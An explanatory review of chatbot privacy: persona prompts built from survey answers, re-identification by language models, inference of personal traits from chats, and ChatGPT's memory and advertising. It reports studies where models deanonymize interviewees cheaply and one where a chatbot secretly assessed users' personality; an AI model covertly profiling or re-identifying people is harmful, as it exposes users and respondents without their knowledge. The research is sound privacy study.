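The man with the drinking problem may be right that a chatbot won't judge him but wrong that nobody will read what he wrote. His messages go to a company, and the chatbot's discreet tone doesn't affect how that company stores them. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study with 15 long-term users of companion chatbots, separates interpersonal privacy, which an intimate conversation seems to offer, from institutional privacy, which depends on who runs the software.

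Some users assume that the law treats chatbots like therapists. Kwesi and colleagues found that seven of 21 participants believed US health privacy rules such as HIPAA protected their conversations. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare providers and their business associates, and most chatbot companies are neither. Seventeen participants had only vague ideas of how companies stored or used their data. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbots feel private although nothing like professional secrecy governs them.

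Kwesi and colleagues attribute the mistake to human-likeness, saying that participants confused human-like empathy with human-like accountability. Cao and colleagues found some similar evidence. A few of their participants expected an empathic chatbot to protect their data better, and one said he would share more with Flourish than with ChatGPT because he assumed Flourish's creators put security first.

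But participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues gave other reasons. One thought that a chatbot with access to so much research should also have access to the relevant laws, and another assumed that confidentiality was part of the terms she had clicked to accept. People could make the same mistakes about an app that tracks their sleep. Researchers could test whether empathy causes the false belief by giving people the same privacy information with either a warm or an impersonal chatbot, then asking them who can read the conversation.

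A human-like voice may also make people worry less about security. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports a University of Kansas survey of 277 voice-assistant users. Those who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk. Human-likeness was not directly linked to perceived risk. The survey does not establish the headline's causal claim, since people who worry less about security may simply enjoy these devices more. It also measured perceived risk, not what people told their assistants.

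Many people already consider these conversations private and worry about them, so ignorance is only part of the problem. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US users for *From Awareness to Practice* and found moderate concern but low awareness of privacy policies.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *The privacy paradox of LLMs* that attackers could extract email addresses and phone numbers from popular models with high success rates. In 20 interviews and a survey of 204 people, they also found strong concern about such leaks, but users kept using the models because they found them useful. The study did not measure how much users tell chatbots, and someone who keeps using a chatbot despite their concerns may still tell it less.

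Of the 21 participants interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues, ten left out details or tried to protect themselves in other ways. The other eleven took no precautions, out of trust, resignation or a wish to help improve the technology. One woman asked the chatbot to discuss her problems as if they belonged to a 65-year-old character in a book. This made the conversation feel less personal, but if she was logged in, the company still received the story under her account.

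## How can persona prompts made from survey answers expose private information?

Researchers who build personas from survey answers keep each respondent's answers but leave out the name, much as the woman who described her problems as those of a character in a book left out that they were her own. The researchers can then put new questions to thousands of these personas for much less than a new survey would cost. But leaving out the names protects respondents only if nobody can recognise them from their answers.

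### From questionnaire to persona

Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues built 5,246 personas from ALLBUS, the German General Social Survey (*German General Personas*, 2025). They renamed the collection the German General Social Survey Personas in 2026. Each persona corresponds to one person who took the survey between April and September 2023.

Every persona has a core of basic facts, such as gender, age, region, education, income, nationality and occupation. To choose among the hundreds of other answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict each of 406 survey variables from the other 405. They recorded the ten most useful predictors of each variable and ranked the predictors by their total importance scores. The ranking has 380 variables because the other 26 never reached a top ten. Anyone using the collection picks a number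 *k*, and each persona contains the core plus the respondent's answers to the *k* highest-ranked questions. Not every ALLBUS participant gets every question, so with *k* at 380 the average persona has 242 of these answers.

The two highest-ranked variables are a person's attitude to workers immigrating from outside the EU and their willingness to voice political opinions among friends and at work. An answer ranks highly if it helps to predict many others, so the ranking also shows roughly which answers reveal the most about a person.

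The personas come either as JSON, a format with labelled fields, or as prose, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the JSON. The researchers checked 80 of the prose versions and found 69 accurate. The errors included garbled double negatives and missing attributes, so someone who identified a respondent from the prose might also attribute to them an opinion they don't hold.

The researchers' example prompt describes a 50-year-old man in a large city in western Germany. He has an intermediate school certificate and no degree, works in assembly and takes home between €1,250 and €1,374 a month. He wants to limit immigration from outside the EU and is willing to speak up about politics. The model must predict whether he agrees that, given how the future looks, it is hardly justifiable to bring children into the world. Its output is limited to one token, which is enough to choose "agree"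 or "disagree".

### Who could learn what

A persona prompt made from someone's survey answers could expose private information in three ways. Somebody might identify the respondent, or infer things that the respondent didn't disclose in the survey. The company running the model might receive the answers. And people who talk to the persona might reveal secrets of their own.

Researchers can keep survey answers away from outside companies by running a model on their own machines. Rupprecht and colleagues did so for their simulations, but they used Gemini, a hosted model, to write the prose. That probably exposed little, because the data are already public. The tutorial *German General Personas* for QSTN, software that puts questionnaires to language models, includes code that downloads the personas from GitHub without a login. In a follow-up study, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population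 Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran all their experiments on local models to prevent leaks and sent OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only the wording of the survey questions, to have it shortened.

The precaution matters more for unpublished data. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each and had OpenAI's GPT-4o condense transcripts into bullet points.

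In most survey simulations, a script supplies the persona's description and the question, and the model returns an answer, so there is no user who could confide in the persona. The risk to users arises only when somebody puts a persona into conversation, for example by giving a companion chatbot a real respondent's job, region and opinions. Experiments on reciprocal disclosure suggest that such details could prompt users to reveal their own, but nobody seems to have tested this with a survey-derived persona. Such a chatbot would also put the respondent's privacy at risk, because it could repeat their answers to anyone who asked about its life.

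### How many people fit the description?

If attributes are independent of each other, the expected number of people who fit a description is the size of the population multiplied by the share of people with each attribute:

`E = N × s1 × s2 × … × sn`

The population and shares below are invented round numbers, chosen to show how quickly the total falls for the assembly worker.

| Attribute | Illustrative share | People left |
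|---|---|---|
| Adult living in Germany | | 70,000,000 |
| Male | 50% | 35,000,000 |
| Aged exactly 50 | 1.6% | 560,000 |
| Western Germany | 80% | 448,000 |
| Large city | 30% | 134,400 |
| Intermediate certificate, no degree | 25% | 33,600 |
| Assembly job | 2% | 672 |
| Net income of €1,250 to €1,374 | 5% | 34 |

If half of these men shared each of his two political attitudes, only about eight would fit the whole persona. But a stranger usually can't look up those attitudes. An attacker uses facts they already know to identify a person, then learns the rest from the persona. Someone who knew an assembly worker's age, schooling and pay, and found this persona, would have about a one in 34 chance that it described him.

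The formula also gives the probability that a person is unique. If each other person in the population fits the description with probability `p = s1 × s2 × … × sn`, the chance that none of them does is `(1 − p)^(N − 1)`, or about `e^(−E)`. This chance is practically zero when `E` is 34, 37% when `E` is 1 and 90% when `E` is 0.1.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population. A rough calculation for a postcode area with 8,000 residents gives the same figure. Two genders and 80 years of birth dates make 58,400 possible combinations, so each resident shares theirs with an average of 8,000 / 58,400, or 0.14, other residents. At that average, about 87% of residents are unique. The exact match is partly luck, since real areas vary in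 size and ages are not evenly spread.

The assembly worker's persona gives his age in years and which half of the country he lives in. Under the invented shares above, 448,000 men are that age and live in that half.

### When attributes go together

Multiplying simple shares gives the wrong answer when attributes are correlated. The correct calculation uses the share of people with each attribute among those who fit the description so far:

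`E = N × P(a1) × P(a2 | a1) × P(a3 | a1, a2) × …`

An analyst who assumes that these attributes are independent could overstate or understate the risk. If 8% of 50-year-old men with this schooling in western German cities work in assembly, compared with 2% of all adults, the final count rises from 34 to 134. But if most of these assembly workers work full time and earn more than he does, perhaps only 0.5% of them have such a low income, compared with 5% of adults. The count then falls to 13. The analyst would need data on combinations of attributes to know which error the assumption causes.

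Some respondents also stand out much more than others. One persona in the QSTN tutorial describes a Polish secretary in her early thirties with a bachelor's degree, who lives in a small or medium-sized town in eastern Germany. Probably far fewer people match her description than match a typical German respondent's, so the average risk for the whole collection would be a poor estimate of hers.

### Unique in a survey, common in a country

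A survey of 5,246 people out of 70 million adults includes roughly one in 13,300. If 34 men fit the assembly worker's description and everyone was equally likely to take part, the chance that none of the other 33 is in the file is more than 99%. If the description fitted 1,000 other people instead of 33, the chance would still be 93%. A stranger who finds only one matching persona therefore can't conclude that it belongs to the man they have in mind.

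But a wife or colleague who knows that he took part only has to distinguish him from the other 5,245 respondents, and a few ordinary facts about him would probably be enough. They could then read his views on religion, immigration and much else.

Coarsening the fields, or making them less exact, helps mainly against strangers. Putting the worker in a ten-year age group would raise the number of matches about tenfold. Replacing his income band with one that covers a quarter of the population would multiply that number by another five, to nearly 1,700, so a stranger's guess would be right about once in 1,700 attempts. But the worker would still have an 88% chance of being the only match in the survey, so a colleague who knew he had taken part could probably still find him.

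Rupprecht and colleagues used ALLBUScompact, an openly available version of the survey that gives less detail on age, origin, occupation and income and omits precise locations. Omitting locations probably protects respondents a great deal, as Sweeney's result suggests. The other fields lose only some detail, though, since the example persona still has an exact age and an income band only €125 wide.

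Adding opinions can undo this protection in principle. Twenty-six independent yes-or-no questions that split the population evenly have about 67 million possible combinations of answers, nearly one for every adult. Survey answers are correlated, so it would take more than 26 to single someone out, but a persona with 242 answers is almost certainly unique in the country. To identify the person, an attacker would need a second source that listed many of the same answers next to a name. Such sources sometimes exist, and Lermen and colleagues recall that Narayanan and Shmatikov used a few film preferences to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

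### Re-identification with language models

Language models have made it much easier to re-identify people from ordinary text. Three studies in 2026 used interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined scientists who mentioned a publication. Lermen and colleagues examined those who discussed past research, and also tested profiles from the technology forum Hacker News. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and added 822 synthetic ones about real people.

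| Study | Material | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226 |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 43 |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47–48% with the five best set-ups |

The success rates depend heavily on how many people are counted in the total. Nine of 33 is 27%, but nine of all 125 scientists is 7%, and 43 of 1,250 is 3.4%. Li's six matches were to publications, some of which may have had several authors, though a thesis identifies one person. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants' names, so the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a match to a real interview was correct.

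Lermen and colleagues could check the answers in the Hacker News test because these users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The model named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in 86. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish their names are probably easier to find than people who take care to hide.

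Wen and Li's synthetic interviews have a similar bias. Wen and Li used a language model to write the interviews from public information about people who had answered questions on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves. The researchers therefore had known identities to test against, but most survey respondents have a smaller public presence.

The results are still worrying for published interviews. The six strongest set-ups with web search were right in 89% to 97% of the cases where they expressed high confidence, so an attacker could ignore their less confident guesses. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the synthetic interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Masking the names of people, places and organisations often did not prevent identification. In a sample of transcripts that models had identified before masking, at least one model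 could still identify the interviewee afterwards in 85% of cases.

The low cost of these attacks may matter more than the models' skill. Lermen and colleagues note that their models use the same clues a good human investigator would, but they spent between $1 and $4 per profile. Li spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes per transcript. At these prices, an attacker no longer needs a particular reason to investigate each person.

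None of these studies tried to identify people from survey-derived personas, and their results do not apply directly to such personas. A scientist who describes an unusual project in an interview may have published it under her own name, but an assembly worker's opinion on immigration probably appears nowhere on the web in a form that identifies him. A stranger with a search engine therefore seems a much smaller threat to the German respondents than an acquaintance who knows they took part. Park and colleagues' transcripts would be a more promising target if they leaked, because they average 6,491 words and cover childhood, family and major life events.

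### Inferring what respondents never said

A model may also reveal something about a respondent whose identity is already known, by predicting answers the person never gave. To measure how good their simulations were, Park and colleagues put each participant's whole interview into a prompt and asked the model to predict the person's answers to 177 questions from the US General Social Survey. It got 69% right, compared with 27% expected from random guessing. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time.

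The model was therefore 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers. When the prompt included only age, gender, race and political ideology, the figure was 71%. Most of the model's success came from facts that an acquaintance might know anyway, but the interview improved its accuracy. This result measures both the quality of the simulation and the loss of privacy, because researchers who make a simulation of a person more faithful also make a better tool for guessing that person's views.

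Leaving a sensitive detail out of a persona may not keep it private. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote personas from people's survey answers, film reviews or shopping histories and inferred 11 characteristics, including religion, party, income and race. In a pilot test on the General Social Survey, 81% of its high-confidence inferences were correct.

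Lee and colleagues published their code but withheld personas linked to individual records, because these could make re-identification easier. Rupprecht and colleagues published their German personas, and the difference is partly explained by their source, which was already open to the public. But a ready-made description in plain prose is easier to search and use than a table of coded answers, so publishing it may increase the risk somewhat even if it contains no new facts.

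### Richer collections

Other researchers have gathered data specifically to simulate individuals, often calling these simulations "digital twins". *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents one such dataset, from a representative sample of Americans.

| | German personas | Twin-2K-500 | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,246 | 2,058 | 1,052 |
| Material per person | Core facts and up to 380 ranked answers | 500 questions, 2.4 hours on average | Two-hour interview, surveys and experiments |
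| Originally collected for simulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual data | Public | Public | Restricted |

According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the questions in Twin-2K-500 included 19 personality tests, 11 measures of cognitive ability and 10 tests of economic preferences. An employer or insurer who identified a participant could learn things that few people would choose to share with them. Somebody who knows that a friend took part might recognise the friend from these detailed answers, even though the data contain no life story that a search engine could match.

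The profiles can also grow as participants answer more questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes further answers from the same participants, which researchers can link to the original data through each twin's identification number. This lets them compare a simulation with the real person on new questions, but it also means that re-identifying a person once would expose all their answers in both datasets. By the time of that study, people had downloaded Twin-2K-500 about 15,000 times.

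Park and colleagues restrict access to their simulated people. Any researcher can see combined answers to a fixed set of questions, but only those who pass a review can ask individual simulations new questions. This reduces the risk from strangers, though a reviewed researcher who knew a participant could still learn a great deal about them.

### Fewer answers and a better fit

More personal data did not make the German simulations more accurate. Rupprecht and colleagues tested personas of different lengths on 27 survey questions they had set aside. They compared predicted and real answers using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The best result overall came from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using personas with only the core facts and the two highest-ranked answers. Its predictions tended to get worse with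 more answers, perhaps because these added irrelevant details.

For this purpose, the researchers could have left out the other 378 variables without losing accuracy. PersonaHub, a collection of personas not based on survey data, produced distributions about as close to the real ones as the German personas did. If that result holds up, some simulations may not need real respondents' records at all.

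The test measured only how well the model reproduced the population's overall distribution of answers. If 50 of 100 respondents agree with a statement and 50 disagree, a model that gets every respondent wrong will still predict 50 agreements and 50 disagreements, which matches the population perfectly. A short persona may therefore be good enough to estimate public opinion but poor at predicting what one person thinks.

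Simulating individuals seems to require more data, though less than researchers have collected. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency fell only from 85% to 79%. Fröhling and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, structured survey answers worked about as well as interviews. Using them could help protect privacy, because fixed answers are harder than life stories to match with information on the web.

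Fröhling and colleagues gave each persona five attributes chosen for the question being asked and got the best results with the attributes most strongly correlated with the answer. A project with one question could do the same and release five relevant answers per person instead of hundreds. A general-purpose collection can't do this because its creators don't know what people will ask.

### Does consent to a survey cover simulation?

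People who answer a social survey presumably expect researchers to analyse their answers. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that simulations raise concerns about participants' privacy, but argue that their own work adds no risk because they reuse existing data and keep it on local machines. There is a good case for this view, since statisticians have long used some people's answers to estimate how others would have replied. Rupprecht and colleagues used random forests for the same prediction task as their language models. If consent covers the random forests, there seems little reason for it to exclude a language model that produces the same kind of table.

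Anyone can also put any question to a published persona, including one the respondent would have refused to answer. The QSTN tutorial suggests asking the personas which party they would vote for. The answer is only a prediction, but someone who recognises the respondent may take it for that person's real opinion. It is not clear that respondents who agreed to statistical research also agreed to this, and neither German paper's ethics section discusses whether they agreed to be simulated. Rupprecht and colleagues do warn that researchers may use synthetic respondents to avoid ethical review because no human participants are involved, although every persona in their own collection is based on a human participant.

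Park and colleagues directly asked participants for consent to be simulated. They told participants that the models would simulate how they might behave or answer questions, that complete anonymity was difficult, and that future models might infer more from the same data. Nobody can give fully informed consent to inferences that no model can yet make, but these participants at least knew that such inferences were possible.

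Consent to publication can also leave people with a false sense of safety. Li asked Anthropic to take down its interview transcripts, at least temporarily, and to seek new consent. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic attributed nothing to anyone, but a participant could easily have thought that nobody else would be able to link their answers to them.

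People may change their minds about sharing their answers once they see what a simulation can do. Park and colleagues promised to remove participants' data on request for the next 25 years, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a log that lets participants see how researchers use their simulations. Researchers can keep such promises only while they control the data. A participant in Twin-2K-500 could ask to have their answers removed from the official copy, but this wouldn't remove them from copies that others have already downloaded.

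## What can be learned about users from their conversations, and who may use it?

A chatbot user's profile can contain what they stated outright, what the software stored as memory, and what a model inferred from everything else. Daily users' conversations may cover more of their lives than any questionnaire, but unlike survey respondents, they have no list of the questions they answered.

### What ChatGPT writes down

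For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 80 users requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. The histories of 65 users contained memories, 2,050 in all, which the researchers used GPT-4o to sort by content.

| Content | Share of entries | Share of participants with such an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
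| Especially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks it to. Users explicitly requested 4% of the entries. Even if those were all sensitive, ChatGPT would still have stored about two fifths of the sensitive entries without an explicit request. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

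The psychological entries mostly recorded wishes and goals, but some were more personal. One noted that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another noted that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Someone might infer either fact from a shopping history, but would rarely find it stated there. These entries came from ChatGPT's older note-taking tool, and the rebuilt version may store a different mix.

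### Three harmless remarks

Suppose that in one week a woman in her thirties asks a chatbot how to make alcohol-free cocktails, whether supermarket brie is pasteurised, and which pillow suits someone who has to sleep on their side. Together, these questions suggest that she may be pregnant, even though she never mentions it.

If 4% of women a user's age are pregnant, the odds that she is pregnant are 1 to 24 before she asks the chatbot anything. Each question she asks multiplies those odds by how many times more likely a pregnant woman is to ask it than a woman who isn't pregnant. All the figures here are invented.

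| Question | Times more likely if pregnant | Probability of pregnancy from this question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-free cocktails | 4 | 14% |
| Pasteurised brie | 10 | 29% |
| Pillow for sleeping on one's side | 6 | 20% |

Given only one of the questions, pregnancy is less likely than not. Together, the questions give odds of `1/24 × 4 × 10 × 6 = 10`, or a probability of 91%.

This calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated among women who aren't pregnant. But a woman might ask all three because a pregnant friend is coming to stay. If there are two such hosts for every four pregnant women, and the hosts ask the same questions, the probability falls to about 63%. A company that acted on this inference would be wrong about more than a third of the women who asked all three questions.

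Someone can paste a conversation into a language model and ask what it suggests about the user, and the model does not need to do this arithmetic explicitly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that personal details in everyday chats may together reveal things that users don't expect.

### How accurately can models infer personal facts?

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models on comments from 520 Reddit profiles. The models guessed up to eight attributes of each writer, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. The best accuracy was about 85% with one guess and 95% with three. One writer had complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guessed that they were in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

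The researchers had no questionnaire answers from these Reddit users, so they read the profiles themselves, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and treated their own conclusions as correct. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers. They recorded only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes (520 profiles times eight), so in most cases they had nothing to compare a guess with. About a quarter of the labels were for sex, which a random guess would get right half the time, whereas a random guess at a city would almost always be wrong.

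Human readers could already draw such conclusions, but Staab and colleagues estimate that models did so at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast. At that speed, models would take less than half an hour to label the profiles, which took the researchers about 112 hours.

The comments came from forums where people were likely to discuss themselves. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) criticizes inference tests in general because they tend to use material selected for its sensitive content. Most online writing is noisier, and someone building a profile may not know in advance which attributes to look for.

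Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, later ran a test on chatbot conversations with simulated users. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their troubles. They told it to treat personal information as private and keep sensitive matters vague. Another model then read only the conversation and tried to reconstruct 21 attributes of the person.

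It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Longer conversations did not expose noticeably more than short ones.

All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, but this partly reflects the study's design. The researchers drew two thirds of the profiles from people with moderate or serious distress, and every conversation was about emotional difficulties, so a guess based on the topic alone would often have been correct. The simulated users disclosed about as much overall as clients in real counselling transcripts, but a model with a person's profile in its prompt may produce hints about it that the person would not.

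### Personality from fifteen messages

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 US participants each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants knew that it was an AI but not what the study was about. They then completed a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and GPT-4 estimated the same traits from their transcripts.

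The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot with one of three instructions. The correlations below are averages over the five traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly telling which of two users scores higher on a trait, which would be 50% by guessing. The conversion uses the formula `1/2 + arcsin(r)/π`, which assumes normally distributed scores.

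| Chatbot's instructions | Correlation with questionnaire | Chance of ranking two users correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly assess the user's personality | 0.443 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | 54% |

Fifteen messages to an ordinary assistant revealed very little about personality. A year of messages might reveal much more, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. It shows that a company can learn more by instructing its chatbot to ask the right questions. Users may not mind, since participants found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was just getting to know them.

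They also rated the plain assistant as the least human-like of the three. But, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots that learned more also asked personal questions, so this is weak evidence that human-likeness helped.

### When the profile is wrong

Real conversations contain many remarks that reveal little about the person who typed them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used Llama 3.3 to extract lasting attributes of users from real ChatGPT conversations and from synthetic ones written for research. Three annotators judged 1,983 of these attributes. The share they found problematic was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations, so tests on synthetic users probably make profiling look more reliable than it is.

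GPT-5.4 sorted 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain. In 54% of them, the model had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 20%, the visible conversation contained no evidence for the inferred attribute. In 16%, the model had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user. One user had asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, and the model recorded the applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's own.

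The annotators often disagreed with each other. Because they were not the users, they could judge whether a conversation supported an attribute but not whether the attribute was true. For example, someone who asks for one French translation may be learning French even if the conversation doesn't show it.

ChatGPT's own memories seem to be more accurate, though less so than the headline figure in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* suggests. The study describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in what users said, but 84% is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The average drops to 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that triggered it.

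GPT-4o's ratings of the same entries are more informative. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the 9% may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see. ChatGPT also saved something after only about one message in eleven, while Llama had to list everything a conversation expressed or implied, which makes mistakes more likely.

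A wrong profile can harm someone even though it reveals no secret. The woman with the pregnant friend might see advertisements for prams on a tablet she shares with her parents, and have to explain them. The same advertisements could be painful for a woman who has just had a miscarriage. A false note about marketing experience could end up in a job application. Errors may also spread, since the overlap figures suggest that ChatGPT's earlier memories influence later ones. Users can read and delete saved memories, but if a system infers something while choosing an answer or an advertisement, there may be no record for them to correct.

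### Training, storage and human readers

According to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), OpenAI can train its models on chats from personal plans unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. ChatGPT's memory feature has separate controls.

The legal exception applied in May 2025, when a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months, and most of the users affected had nothing to do with the dispute.

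People may also read the chats. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) refers to an earlier investigation of Project Lily by the news site 404 Media. In that project, contractors read real users' ChatGPT prompts.

Chats have also become public. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks from language models, cites a news report that 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok had appeared on Google. Users had pressed a share button, which created web pages that search engines could index. Many presumably did not intend to share their chats with everyone.

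### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for them in Gemini, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The US test began on 9 February. By 11 August, OpenAI had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The labelled ads appear below answers on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

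ChatGPT's ad system always uses the current conversation to choose ads, so a user who asks about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that if personalised ads are on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users can turn personalisation off and still see ads based on the current chat. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never chats or memories.

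Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. According to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for personalised ads but not for generic ones, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and sees an ad next to the answer.

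OpenAI does not show ads to accounts that it believes belong to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it allows no political advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads that people see on its platforms. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics or health to choose ads.

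Meta's exclusion limits which conversations can influence an ad, while OpenAI's limits where an ad can appear. OpenAI's rule leaves open whether a chat about depression could influence an ad beside a later chat about holidays. Neither rule obviously covers the woman's questions about cocktails, brie and pillows. A filter could correctly classify each question as ordinary shopping or cooking, but a system that combined them could still treat her as pregnant.

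Other companies have taken different positions on advertising. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reported that Microsoft's Copilot already carried ads and that Anthropic had run a campaign promising that Claude would not. In spring 2026, Search Engine Land reported that neither Gemini nor Claude showed ads, though Google had not ruled them out.

OpenAI separately shares user data to advertise its own products elsewhere. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that OpenAI told users in an email dated 30 April 2026 that it shares cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners. The setting that allows this was on by default for two free accounts that WIRED checked. OpenAI says it converts email addresses and phone numbers into coded strings before sharing them, and doesn't share conversations with these partners.

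### What buyers and auditors have seen

404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to find out what an advertiser can do. The ads told readers that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. The order form asked for "context hints", a description of the conversations in which an ad might be relevant, and 404 Media described people discussing privacy and current technology. OpenAI treats these hints as guidance for its matching system, not as exact rules.

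Cox found that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. Advertisers can target ads at the people on a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, and can use smaller lists only to exclude people. The minimum prevents someone from aiming an ad at one former partner, but a large retailer could reach its own customers and combine the list with a hint about what they are discussing.

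Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts representing different incomes and ethnic groups and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, if two accounts differed by $50,000, the richer one's odds would be about 36% of the poorer one's (`0.98^50` ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no significant effect of race but did not have enough accounts to rule one out.

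The study could not determine what caused the income gap, and ChatGPT may not have inferred anyone's income. Location could explain the gap, because the researchers based the accounts on the characteristics of neighbourhoods and OpenAI uses general location to choose ads. Advertisers' choices or differences between the simulated conversations could also explain it.

### From a disclosure to a targeted advertisement

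What a user says can lead to a targeted ad only if a company collects it, a model infers something useful from it, the company's rules and the user's settings permit its use, and a system delivers a matching ad. Companies routinely collect what users say. ChatGPT's memories show that a commercial product draws inferences from it, and OpenAI's policy allows past chats and memories to influence ads when personalisation is on. The purchases by 404 Media and the ads collected by Lurie and colleagues confirm that systems deliver matching ads.

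None of this evidence documents every step from a user's disclosure to an ad, and none of it shows that ChatGPT has inferred that somebody is lonely or anxious and chosen an ad for that reason. The ads in the audit mostly promoted the advertiser in general, and 404 Media's ads had the same text for everyone. In the advertising that buyers and auditors have observed, ChatGPT matches people to ready-made messages, which is less personal than writing a new message to suit each person's character.

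## Are messages tailored to the individual more persuasive?

Suppose a campaign for stricter animal-welfare rules in a farming referendum uses a language model to write its messages, and knows that one voter is a vegetarian. Knowing this helps the campaign only if a message tailored to her persuades her more than the model's best general message.

Many experiments measure more than the effect of tailoring. If researchers compare a tailored message with no message, they measure the combined effect of its facts, style and tailoring. If they compare a model's tailored message with a human writer's, the model's may be more persuasive because the model has more information about the subject. Psychologists often compare a message that suits the reader's character with one that suits the opposite character, but the difference may arise because the mismatched message puts people off.

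### When tailoring can help

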